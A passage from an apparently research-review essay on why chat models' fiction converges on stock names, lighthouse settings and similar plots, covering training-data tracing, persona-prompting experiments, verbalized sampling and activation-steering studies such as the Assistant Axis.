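Of the four models in Hamilton and Mimno's survey, only OLMo has public training data, so they could look for the source of the words only in OLMo's data. They counted the words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in OLMo's pretraining and post-training text. They trained a classifier to identify the fiction in the training text. In a test it found 98% of the fiction, but about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were something else. These are the rates per million words, with OLMo's own stories for comparison.

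| | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | OLMo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the training data can't explain how often the model uses them.

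For the names, the data may still explain which one the model prefers. Elara is the most common of the three in the post-training stories, followed by Elias and then Mara, and OLMo's own stories have the same order with much larger gaps. Suppose that training sharpens preferences by raising each name's frequency to some power $k$. If $p$ is a name's rate in the data and $q$ its rate in the model's stories, then for any two names $a$ and $b$

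$$\frac{q_a}{q_b} = \left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)^k.$$

Elara is about twice as common as Elias in the data and 7.4 times as common in the output, which gives a $k$ of 2.8. For Elias and Mara, the ratio grows from 2.4 in the data to 10.5 in the output, which gives a $k$ of 2.7. Three names are far too few to establish a rule, and the two values of $k$ may be close by chance. But the optimization claim does predict that the output will exaggerate a preference already present in the data.

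The lighthouse is harder to explain, because the word is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels, yet OLMo uses it almost 200 times as often as those stories do. But the overall rate may be the wrong comparison, since many of the post-training stories are fan fiction, which takes its characters and setting from an existing series. The prompt "Write a story" leaves everything open, so the relevant figure is how often lighthouses appear in answers to equally open requests, which Hamilton and Mimno don't report. They do find that the lighthouse stories are concentrated in generic fiction, although these stories don't dominate any topic there.

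The core words are more common in the later stages of post-training, appearing in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the RL stories. Preference training may have taught the model to write about lighthouses, but these figures can't establish that because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs would do little to teach the model to favour lighthouses.

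The tracing shows that OLMo's post-training data contained the stock words and that the model uses them far more than simple imitation would predict. It doesn't show that those 3,053 stories caused the habit, which someone could test by retraining the model without them. For the other three models, Hamilton and Mimno can only suggest that the developers probably used the same preference data.

Shared data is a realistic possibility. About three quarters of OLMo's post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it, so one company's model can pick up habits from another company's Assistant. Pretraining text is a less likely source of Elara, the name OLMo uses most, because the name is so rare there. Pretraining text may become a likelier source of such names in future. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse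 Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that machine-written stories about a character of that name are now flooding self-published books and YouTube, where future models may learn from them.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many post-training stories, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice. Their explanation supports the optimization claim if training only penalized those other stories, but it supports the persona claim if training taught the model to play a character too cautious to tell them.

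### The same plots without the same words

Models might share names and settings but still tell different stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, using 44 premises from WritingPrompts. For each premise, they took two stories by people and two by each of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They formed triplets, each with a reference story and two candidates, and asked which candidate was closer to the reference in theme, events and outcome. They told human judges to ignore names, setting and style, so a lighthouse keeper called Elias appearing in two stories would not count as a similarity.

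People judged 100 triplets, each made up of a reference story and two candidates. When one model wrote the reference and the candidates were by another model and a person, the judges chose the model's story 91% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, they chose a model's story over another person's in 8 of 11 triplets.

To cover all 53,240 triplets, Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 summarize each story's theme, events and outcome, then compared embeddings of the summaries. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. If all stories were equally similar, a candidate would win half its comparisons. A second story by the same model usually won 80% to 90% of them, while a second story by a person, compared with a human reference, won 31%.

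A person's story can be closer to a model's than to another person's, even if the model imitated no one. If the human stories are random points on a circle with a radius of 1 and the model's story is at the centre, it is at distance 1 from every human story. Two random points on the circle are more than 1 apart whenever the angle between them is over 60 degrees, which happens two times in three. So a human story would be closer to the model's than to a second human story in two thirds of comparisons. In a space with many dimensions, this would be true of almost all comparisons.

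Thennal D K and Hatzel think the largest models have moved toward such a centre. They had GPT-5 judge the stories directly and kept only its most confident judgements. A second human story won 50% of its comparisons against small OLMo models, 22% against models with around 30 billion parameters, and 7% against the leading companies' models. The researchers attribute the trend to scale and post-training. But the groups of models also differ in developer and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

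The small OLMo models are better evidence on post-training because they are versions of one model. When each model wrote two stories from the same premise, the SFT version's stories were less alike than any other model's, while the DPO and RL versions were much more repetitive. This matches the earlier comparisons of training stages. Plots from different OLMo versions were about as similar as two plots from the same version, and they resembled each other more than they resembled plots from other developers' models. If having an assistant persona were enough to determine the plot, a shared origin should matter less than it does here.

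Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried to restore variety. They showed each model all the earlier stories for a premise, including those by other models, and asked for a story as different from them as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to human stories. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made the SFT version's output noticeably more varied but had little effect after DPO, possibly because the alternatives had become too improbable for a higher temperature to bring them back.

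### Similar answers to other open-ended requests

The best-known claim that different companies' models converge comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. The average similarity between two models' answers, measured with semantic embeddings, was between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers also shared wording, such as the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used to describe a line of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with other models' output as possible causes, but they don't test either.

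Much of the similarity in these scores comes from the models answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some convergence remains. Neither team had a set of human answers for comparison, and people might also compare time to a river more than to anything else. Thennal D K and Hatzel's human stories are valuable because they provide that kind of baseline.

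Jiang and colleagues also compared people's ratings of answers with reward models' scores. The two agreed less when people considered the answers about equally good. Correlations tend to fall when the range of quality is narrow, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Still, a reward model that consistently scores one of several equally good stories higher would push a model toward that story, even though readers had no such preference. The optimization claim requires only a small bias of this kind, as long as it is consistent.

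### The lighthouse story in other voices

None of this establishes that the models share a voice. Joan Petrie's harbour inspector could tell the lighthouse story:

> Lamp out at 2.15. The keeper, one Elias, could offer no explanation that I was prepared to write down.

So could the girl:

> Elias lived in the lighthouse and he let me hold the big key and it smelled like pennies.

By Hamilton and Mimno's count, these would be equally typical, because both contain Elias and a lighthouse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues replaced the characters' names and found that the variety of word pairs in the stories hardly changed. A new name affects few word pairs, so this is little evidence about voice, but it does show that a writer can remove the most obvious repetition without changing the rest of the prose.

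The semantic similarity scores also seem not to reflect voice. In Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison, answers to unrelated requests had an average similarity of 0.111 when both came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Yet Reinhart and colleagues' classifier could often identify a model from its grammar alone. High similarity between two companies' models on this measure is therefore not evidence that they write the same way, and the grammatical differences suggest that they don't.

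Thennal D K and Hatzel asked GPT-5 which candidate was closer in narrative voice and point of view, as well as plot and theme, but they report only the overall judgements. Publishing the separate answers would show whether GPT-5 found the models as similar in voice as in plot. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compares stories by eight models with human ones, but examines the characters rather than the narrators. It finds that the models' characters are more likely than those in the human stories to change during a story, for example from sadness to joy.

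Machine-written stories over-explain their themes and tend to have tidy plots with a single thread, according to research from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind reported in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. This is the best hint of a shared authorial habit, and like Petrie's opposite habit, it could show through any narrator. The researchers also found habits peculiar to particular models, such as ChatGPT's frequent use of dream sequences and Gemini's frequent description of characters. The Assistants may therefore resemble one another as authors while differing in their mannerisms. But people who rate stories may prefer a clear moral, and training toward that preference would also produce over-explaining in every company's model.

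## Experiments that assign the model a different persona

If the Assistant's habits narrow a chat model's fiction, telling the model to write as someone else should widen it. Experiments that test this need to separate differences between the personas from a wider range within each one, because ten personas can make a collection of stories look varied even when the model writes the same story every time it uses a given persona.

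The earlier formula for variance across speakers applies here too, except that the researchers now choose the speakers. If each persona writes the same number of stories, the total variance is the average variance within personas plus the variance between their means. In an invented example that again uses average sentence length as a stand-in for voice, the model's stories average 16 words a sentence with no persona, 10 when it writes as the harbour inspector, and 22 when it writes as the nine-year-old girl.

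| | Variance within | Variance between | Total | Spread in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Inspector and girl, each as narrow as before | 4 | 36 | 40 | 6.3 |
| Inspector and girl, each with more range | 25 | 36 | 61 | 7.8 |

In the middle row, the personas triple the spread, but ten stories written as the inspector are still as similar to one another as ten written as the Assistant.

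If the persona claim is right, variance between personas should be large. The optimization claim can be tested by measuring the variance within each persona, which should stay small if that claim is right. However, researchers can raise the variance between personas just by picking stranger ones. The variance within a persona should be compared with how much a single human writer varies in a single voice, since one narrator isn't expected to vary as much as many different narrators.

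### Plot ideas from ten personas

In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025), an OpenAI model invented ten people with different backgrounds, tastes and ways of thinking, such as Carlos, who is from the Caribbean and loves comedy, and Sofia, a Latin American dancer who loves magical realism. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plot summaries in the style of each persona, all about an adventure on another planet. These are lists of ideas rather than fiction, and three sentences leave little room for a narrator.

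Differences between the personas account for only about a quarter of the variance among the 300 plots. The average cosine similarity was 0.874 between two plots by the same persona and 0.829 between plots by different personas. For embeddings of length 1, the mean cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between two plots by the same persona equals the variance within personas, $W$. The mean distance between plots by different personas is $W + \frac{k}{k-1}B$, where $k$ is the number of personas and $B$ is the variance between personas. This gives a $W$ of 0.126 and a $B$ of 0.040.

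Wan and Kalman also ran a generic prompt with no persona 30 times, and those plots had a mean distance of only 0.090. So the plots seem to have varied more under each persona than without one, which would count against the optimization claim. But the generic plots came from an older model, GPT-4, in separate requests. Each persona's plots came from one request for a list, with an instruction not to repeat an earlier plot. The earlier plots were therefore in the model's context, where it could avoid repeating them whatever its persona. Wan and Kalman had also raised the temperature after early lists contained near-duplicates.

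The sample plots suggest that some personas had little effect. Amina (who loves historical fiction), Liam (a scholar who dislikes technology), Sofia, and Elena (who reads graphic novels) each have a plot about an archaeologist and the remains of an ancient or hidden society. Neither of Sofia's samples contains magic. Carlos was by far the most distinctive persona, with plots about sentient gummy bears and a floating hotel in a helium storm. His taste for comedy probably explains this, since it changed the genre.

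In a second phase, 97 people wrote eight-sentence stories with no plot idea, one idea, or up to five ideas drawn from the 300. Stories by people who could see the ideas were no more alike than stories by people who couldn't. An earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), which used a generic prompt, found that such ideas made people's stories more alike. The new experiment had only about a 55% chance of detecting effects of the size it observed. Because people wrote these stories, they are not evidence about a model's voice.

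### Stories and slogans from 32 personalities

In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) had models write fiction from three WritingPrompts premises that ask for very short pieces, such as a story of at most 100 words about a parachute that won't open. They also asked for slogans for a new smartphone and unusual uses for everyday objects. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each request many times, both with a neutral instruction and with 32 personality profiles that combine high and low levels of the Big Five personality traits. For stories, Azad and Baten told the models to let the personality influence tone, voice, imagery and pacing, among other things.

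Their main score is, in effect, the mean cosine distance between a model's outputs divided by the mean cosine distance between human outputs for the same task. A score of 1 means the model's outputs are as varied as people's.

| | Stories, neutral | Stories, 32 profiles | Slogans, neutral | Slogans, 32 profiles | Object uses, neutral | Object uses, 32 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.616 | 0.179 | 0.927 | 0.526 | 0.507 |
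| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.486 | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.960 | 0.309 | 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.446 | 0.724 | 0.660 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.766 |

The profiles increased variety in eight of the nine cases. They closed 78% to 91% of the gap between the model and people for slogans, but only 39% to 50% for stories. A six-word slogan has little room for an author's manner, so a new angle on the phone may be enough to set it apart. In a 100-word story, the same author might still be recognizable despite a new angle.

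The human stories came from 87 people who each wrote one. With the neutral instruction, the comparison is therefore between one author and many, and a single human asked for fifty parachute stories would probably also score below 1. The comparison is fairer with 32 profiles, and all three models still fell well short.

The scores for the profiles barely measure how much the stories varied within each personality. For each premise, Azad and Baten collected 320 stories, ten per profile, and fewer than 3% of the possible pairs come from the same profile. The model could have repeated one story word for word ten times under each profile without lowering the mean distance by more than 3%. The result therefore supports the persona claim's prediction that stories change with the character, but it does not test the optimization claim's prediction.

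In a check that bears more directly on voice, they reduced every story to a one-sentence synopsis, and the neutral scores rose, for example from 0.372 to 0.509 for GPT-5.4. The models were therefore closer to human variety in their plots than in their full texts, which suggests that some of the narrowing is in the prose. But a synopsis also removes setting and detail, so the difference isn't purely stylistic.

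### Personas chosen to be far apart

In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of personas matters. They compared five personas drawn at random from a pool of 997 short descriptions with five selected to differ from one another. To get the second set, they had a language model rewrite descriptions over many rounds and kept the new ones that were unlike the existing ones. A program then chose the five whose two most similar members were as different as possible.

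Gemma 4, an open Google model, wrote the answers. Two of the three tasks, listing unusual uses for objects and naming ten unrelated nouns, were clearly not fiction. In the third, each persona gave ten answers to each of five open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection.

For the open-ended requests, the mean distance between answers was 0.054 with no persona, 0.136 with random personas and 0.202 with the spread-out ones. Moon and colleagues also report how much further apart two answers were, on average, when they came from different personas rather than the same one. This was 0.068 for the random personas and 0.126 for the spread-out ones. Of the 1,225 pairs among fifty answers, 1,000 are from different personas, so for the random personas the variance within each persona is

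$$0.136 - \frac{1000}{1225} \times 0.068 \approx 0.080.$$

The same calculation gives 0.099 for the spread-out personas. The table compares these results with those for the plot ideas. The two experiments used different embedding models, so only figures from the same experiment are comparable.

| | Distance with no persona | Variance within personas | Variance between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
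| Plot ideas, ten personas | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.040 |
| Open-ended requests, five random personas | 0.054 | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| Open-ended requests, five spread-out personas | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.101 |

Roughly two thirds of the gain on the open-ended requests came from differences between personas, and the rest from greater range within each one. That greater range counts against a strict version of the optimization claim, under which each persona's answers should have stayed as close together as the Assistant's. A weaker version could still be true, because a persona's description also gives the model more to write about. A beekeeper can mention hives in one answer and smoke in the next without changing voice.

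A control experiment with nonsense personas makes it less clear that playing a character caused the added variety. Moon and colleagues replaced the content words of real descriptions with invented ones, used these as personas for the task about objects, and deleted the invented words from the answers. The mean distance between valid answers was 0.233, compared with 0.188 for no persona and 0.214 for the spread-out personas. About 31% of the answers were invalid, so nonsense personas are not a practical fix. But unfamiliar text in the prompt can apparently move a model away from its usual answers without giving it a character to play. Researchers studying stories need the same control before they attribute added variety to a persona.

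### Asking a model to keep a writer's voice

The scores in those three persona studies mostly reflect meaning. Rewriting is a better test of style, because the content stays nearly fixed. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had two open models rephrase test questions as 1,200 personas without adding information. The rewritten questions varied more in style than the originals, and their style differed noticeably between personas. Chat models can therefore change their style on request, at least in short factual texts.

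Chat models are worse at preserving an existing style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) took 300 first-person nonfiction narratives, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised each narrative once with each of three prompts. The first asked the model to improve the story, the second only to rewrite it, and the third to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

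Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style and expressed each change as Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by a standard deviation. The average size of the change was 1.11 with the request to improve, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. It was 1.16 with the bare request to rewrite, so the word "improve" did not cause the changes. Asking the model to keep the voice reduced the average to 0.76, but 85% of the changes still went in the same direction. The next table includes some of these features and some from a separate analysis of how the narrators present events.

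| Feature | Asked to improve | Asked to improve and keep the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Fell ($d = -0.5$) | Almost no change |
| Clauses that report an action or perception | Fell ($d = -0.31$) | Almost no change ($d = -0.01$) |
| Abstract nouns such as "realization" | Rose ($d = 0.58$) | Effect 76% smaller |
| Emotion words and word length | Rose | Effect about 55% smaller |
| Variety of vocabulary | Rose 53% | Rose 35% |
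| Share of text made up of its 50 commonest words | Fell 11.5% | Fell 8% |
| First-person pronouns and function words | Fell | Effect only 10–15% smaller |
| Phrases that look back, such as "I now realize" | Rose | Still rose |
| Causal words such as "because" | Fell | Still fell |

Van Nuenen suggests that users can more easily stop a model from adding features than from removing them. The first-person pronouns fit this explanation, but contractions don't, since the models had removed them and the instruction brought them back. The instruction may instead restore what people usually mean by a writer's voice. Contractions are an obvious sign of informality, and the prompt itself mentions emotional tone. Few people would think to list the frequency of "of" and "the", though such words are among the best clues to who wrote a text.

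The increase in looking back also matters for narrators. The invented narrator who began "I was nine that winter" looks back in this way, as someone who has already understood the events. The instruction to preserve the voice restored more of the action but did not remove the hindsight.

Revision also made the 300 writers' accounts more alike. Claude reduced the variation between texts on 45 of 58 features, with a median reduction of 26%. Van Nuenen then tried to match each revised account to its original by style alone. When the prompt had asked for improvement, the matching succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions but for less than 2% of Claude's and Gemini's. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time.

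The models pulled three hundred real voices toward a common style, even though each voice was present in the prompt. On the persona claim, this may be because the Assistant acted as an editor and treated everyone's writing the same way; on the optimization claim, it may be because training had made certain wordings more likely for any writer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and van Nuenen doesn't claim to have found the cause.

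### Several answers from the same Assistant

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2025, called verbalized sampling, which keeps both the template and the persona and requires no further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, illustrates it with a prompt that asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The model might give one joke a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25, and a program then picks a joke at random, weighted by those probabilities.

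The method is based on the guide's claim that people who rate answers systematically prefer familiar, typical text to text that is new to them. If so, the preference data favour typical answers before any training algorithm uses them. West and Potts's poetry annotators may have shared this preference.

A short calculation shows how a mild preference for the familiar could have a large effect. Preference training usually balances two aims, to raise the ratings and to keep the model close to where it started. If $p_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for an answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its rating and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull back toward the starting model, the ideal result is

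$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Now suppose that several stories are equally good, but raters add a bonus of $\alpha \log p_0(y)$ for familiarity. The result becomes

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3, so a story that was twice as likely as another before training is eight times as likely afterwards. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a formula of the same form roughly fitted the names in OLMo's stories. The formula also applies to any speaker, so the most familiar version of the nine-year-old girl would crowd out the others, just as the most familiar Assistant story crowds out other Assistant stories.

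Asking for a list gets around this concentration. A model asked for one joke will usually give the most likely one. A good list of five has to contain five different jokes, so the most likely list includes some that the model would rarely give if asked for only one. In Yun and colleagues' tests, the instruction to "be creative" barely made stories more varied, perhaps because each reply still contained only one story.

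If verbalized sampling makes a model's stories more varied, that counts against the format claim, because the template was present throughout. It also counts against the persona claim. The same Assistant would have written the more varied stories, so its usual narrowness couldn't be a fixed limit on what that character can write. A defender could reasonably reply that the Assistant is versatile but has strong favourites, but would then have to drop the premise that the Assistant is a limited writer and explain the favourites, most naturally by training.

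Verbalized sampling may not need the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all the answers at once, on simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 93.8% for coverage when it also gave probabilities and 92.4% when it didn't. For GPT-4o, the figures were 87.2% and 92.8%. The main benefit seems to come from requesting several answers together, which is also how Wan and Kalman got plots from their personas.

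These questions are not stories, and a list can vary in subject without varying in voice. Five coffee jokes, for example, may all sound like the same comedian. A useful test of literary voice would compare how much style varies among five stories on one subject written in a single reply with how much it varies among five stories from separate requests.

### When the Assistant is only imitating someone

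If persona prompts still produce a narrow range of voices, supporters of the claim that the Assistant persona narrows a model's voice can say that the Assistant is imitating the characters. This explanation has some support, because some features associated with the Assistant stay active inside a model while it plays a role. But if supporters also take a wide range of voices as evidence that the Assistant has gone, no result could count against their claim.

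Looking at how the characters are narrow, as well as how much, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the Assistant is imitating everyone, its habits should turn up in every character's stories. The inspector and the girl would both explain the gesture that the novelist Joan Petrie would have left unexplained, each in their own syntax. But if every story by the girl began with spilled juice, every story by the inspector ended with a complaint about paperwork, and readers found no shared habit, each character would be narrow in its own way. A single limited author would be a poor explanation for that pattern. The optimization claim would explain it easily, because training could have left each character with a few favourite stories.

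Another test is to prompt for the same character in different ways. Researchers could ask a chat model for fifty stories by the girl. They could also give the same model a page in her voice, with no request and no chat template, and have it continue the page fifty times. To control for the template, they could also put that page at the start of the assistant's turn. The base model's continuations of the page, and several pieces by one human writer in the girl's voice, would show how much range to expect.

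If the requested stories were very similar to one another while both sets of continuations varied as much as the base model's, that would strongly support the persona claim. The model would still be able to write varied stories about the girl, and only the Assistant's imitation of her would be narrow. If all the chat model's stories about her were narrow, including the continuations of a plain page, that should count against the claim. Its defenders could still argue that the Assistant was writing those continuations too, but they would need a measure of the Assistant's presence that researchers had fixed before seeing the stories.

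## What the model's internal activations show about who is writing

Researchers can also look for the Assistant behind a story by examining the network while it writes. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If researchers find a pattern in these numbers that marks the Assistant, they can fix it as a measure in advance and then check whether it appears in a story. They can also steer the model, adding a chosen direction to its activations as it writes, to test what that direction does.

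If the persona claim is right, signs of the Assistant should appear in a chat model's activations while it writes fiction. The optimization claim doesn't require them, because training could narrow the writing of any character.

### A map of 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a pattern in three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, including an editor, a gamer, a jester, a ghost and a hive. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also collected answers from each model in its default state, with either no system prompt or one that told it to respond as itself.

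A second language model judged whether each answer played the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. For each role, they then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in the remaining answers. This gave the role's vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The main differences between the roles were found with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Depending on the model, it took between 4 and 19 directions to account for 70% of the variance among the roles. In all three models, the first direction had characters such as the bard or the bohemian at one end and evaluators, analysts and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was very close to the evaluators' end. On the other main directions, it was somewhere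 in the middle.

Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a difference between two averages. If $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation of the default Assistant and $\bar h_r$ is the vector of role $r$, the axis for $R$ roles is

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r.$$

The position of any answer along this axis shows how much the model resembles its default self while writing it.

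A character's position on the axis leaves out part of its activation, as an invented example with only two numbers per activation shows. Suppose the default Assistant is at (8, 3) and three roles (the harbour inspector, the nine-year-old girl and a pirate) average (3, 3). Subtracting that average from the Assistant's activation gives an axis of (5, 0), so only the first number affects a character's position.

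| | Activation | Position on the axis | Activation after steering away by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | (8, 3) | 8 | (4, 3) |
| Inspector | (5, 3) | 5 | (1, 3) |
| Girl | (2, 6) | 2 | (−2, 6) |
| Pirate | (2, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0) |

The axis measures distance from the Assistant, so two stories at the same distance may have very different voices. The girl and the pirate have the same position on the axis, although they are further from each other than the inspector is from the Assistant.

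### Poets, pirates and the default Assistant

Several roles that a reader might associate with a strong voice are among the furthest from the Assistant. The poet is among the five roles least similar to the default state in both Gemma and Qwen, and Qwen's five also include the pirate and the comedian. The bard is near the far end of the first direction in Gemma and Llama. Llama's five least similar roles are less literary and include the procrastinator, the hoarder and the fool.

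This fits only loosely with the premise that the Assistant is a limited writer. The poet's vector comes from answers to questions, not from poems, and the whole space of characters accounts for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations when the models answer ordinary chat messages. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answers. Syntax is part of voice, so much of what makes the girl sound different from the inspector may lie outside this space.

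The first direction is very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions on it. The three companies' Assistants therefore occupy similar positions relative to other characters, which could help explain why they tell similar stories. They still differ in the traits closest to the default state, which include "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" for Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" for Llama.

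*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares English with thirty other languages and finds that each language's axis is only partly aligned with the English one. Alignment tends to be closer for languages with more text on the web. Someone who used the English axis to look for the Assistant in Finnish or Swahili stories might therefore underestimate its presence.

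### Steering away from the Assistant

If the Assistant narrows a model's voice, steering the model away from the Assistant might widen that voice. Lu and colleagues tried this steering with 50 roles close to the Assistant, including lawyer, debugger and researcher. They gave the model a role, asked it questions such as "Who are you?", and steered it along the axis while it answered.

With mild steering, the models played their roles more fully. Qwen normally answered the debugger prompt by giving its own name and developer, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With strong steering, the models' replies became mystical and theatrical. Gemma's judge said "I am the gavel", and Llama's researcher became "a weaver of threads".

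Steering a model away from its Assistant persona doesn't produce the full range of human voices. Lu and colleagues print five of Llama's steered answers, given as a researcher, a planner, a moderator, an engineer and an economist. Four contain both "tapestry" and "symphony", and all five contain "dance" or "dancer". Three of Gemma's five also contain "tapestry". These are selected examples, but five people in different trades would be unlikely to share so many metaphors. One of Qwen's steered characters, a nutritionist, is called Dr. Elara Quinn. Elara was also the most common name in OLMo's stories, so a stock name can appear even under steering.

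Simple geometry helps explain why steering didn't restore variety. It adds the same vector to the activations whatever the model is writing. If two stories have activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering, the difference between them afterwards is

$$(h_i - \alpha v) - (h_j - \alpha v) = h_i - h_j.$$

In the invented example, every character moves four units away from the Assistant, but the characters don't move away from each other. In a real network, later layers can enlarge or shrink the differences between characters. With strong steering, those differences seem to have shrunk, perhaps because the network was working far outside its usual conditions. The failure doesn't refute the persona claim, because pushing every character in the same direction is different from removing the Assistant's influence.

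*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in more ordinary prose. It studied chat models that play the human user in simulated conversations, which developers use to test other systems. These simulated users tend to be too cooperative and too formal. To find a direction for the user's role, the researchers had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted the average activations for one role from those for the other.

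They then asked the model to write requests for 100 goals, such as assembling a piece of furniture, and scored the requests from 1 to 5 on how much they resembled a real user's in brevity, informality and how much information they gave at once. Steering one layer toward the user raised the score from 1.51 to 3.76, a larger increase than they got by prompting the model to write like a user. Steering a chat model along an internal direction can therefore change its style considerably, and prompting it to write as a different speaker doesn't always bring out everything it can do.

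In longer conversations, however, the same steering exaggerated the behaviour that the simulated users were told to show, by 17.9 percentage points on average compared with real users. Jeong and colleagues warn that it may also obscure the differences between users. The steered model sounded less like an assistant and more like a generic user. A novelist who wants twenty distinct narrators would need a different steering direction for each, or a method that changes how much the characters differ.

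### Character directions before post-training

If post-training selects an existing character, a base model should already distinguish the Assistant from other characters. Lu and colleagues tested this by running Gemma's base model on answers that its chat version had written. The resulting role vectors were almost identical to the chat model's, with cosine similarities above 0.99, and the main directions were also similar. Some of this agreement is expected because both models processed the same text and the chat model was made from the base model. The base model's activations distinguished a bard's answers from an analyst's, but this test doesn't show how often the base model would write either.

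Steering the base models gives better evidence of what the axis represents in them. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base versions as they continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With steering toward the Assistant, the speakers in the continuations were more often supportive and professional people, such as therapists and consultants, and less often people with a religious purpose. In both models, the speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

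In Llama, steering toward the Assistant also reduced mentions of traits such as "creative", "curious" and "open-minded". This is the most direct sign in these experiments that the character behind the Assistant might be an unadventurous writer. But the reduction didn't happen in Gemma, and the category of traits also included words such as "smart" and "talented". People's descriptions of themselves are also poor evidence of how they would write.

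*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed such directions through the training of OLMo 3 7B for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Each direction was the difference between the model's average activations when writing about characters with the trait and characters without it. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions taken from the base model could still steer the finished chat model. Humour developed much later than evil and was still weak at the end of pretraining.

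Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of only the impoliteness direction, while DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the characters and post-training mostly strengthens or weakens them. This resembles a change in the speakers' weights in the sum over speakers, as the persona claim would suggest. A larger Olmo model also lost much of its stylistic range during DPO.

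The match in timing is suggestive, but none of the four traits is a way of telling a story. Training can also narrow the writing a direction produces without removing the direction. Suppose a base model's rude characters include a sneering critic, a drunk and a bored teenager. After training, the same direction might still make the model rude, but only as the critic. This would count as a success in the experiment, since the answers were scored for how rude they were and not for how much they differed.

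### Requests for a voice and requests for help with writing

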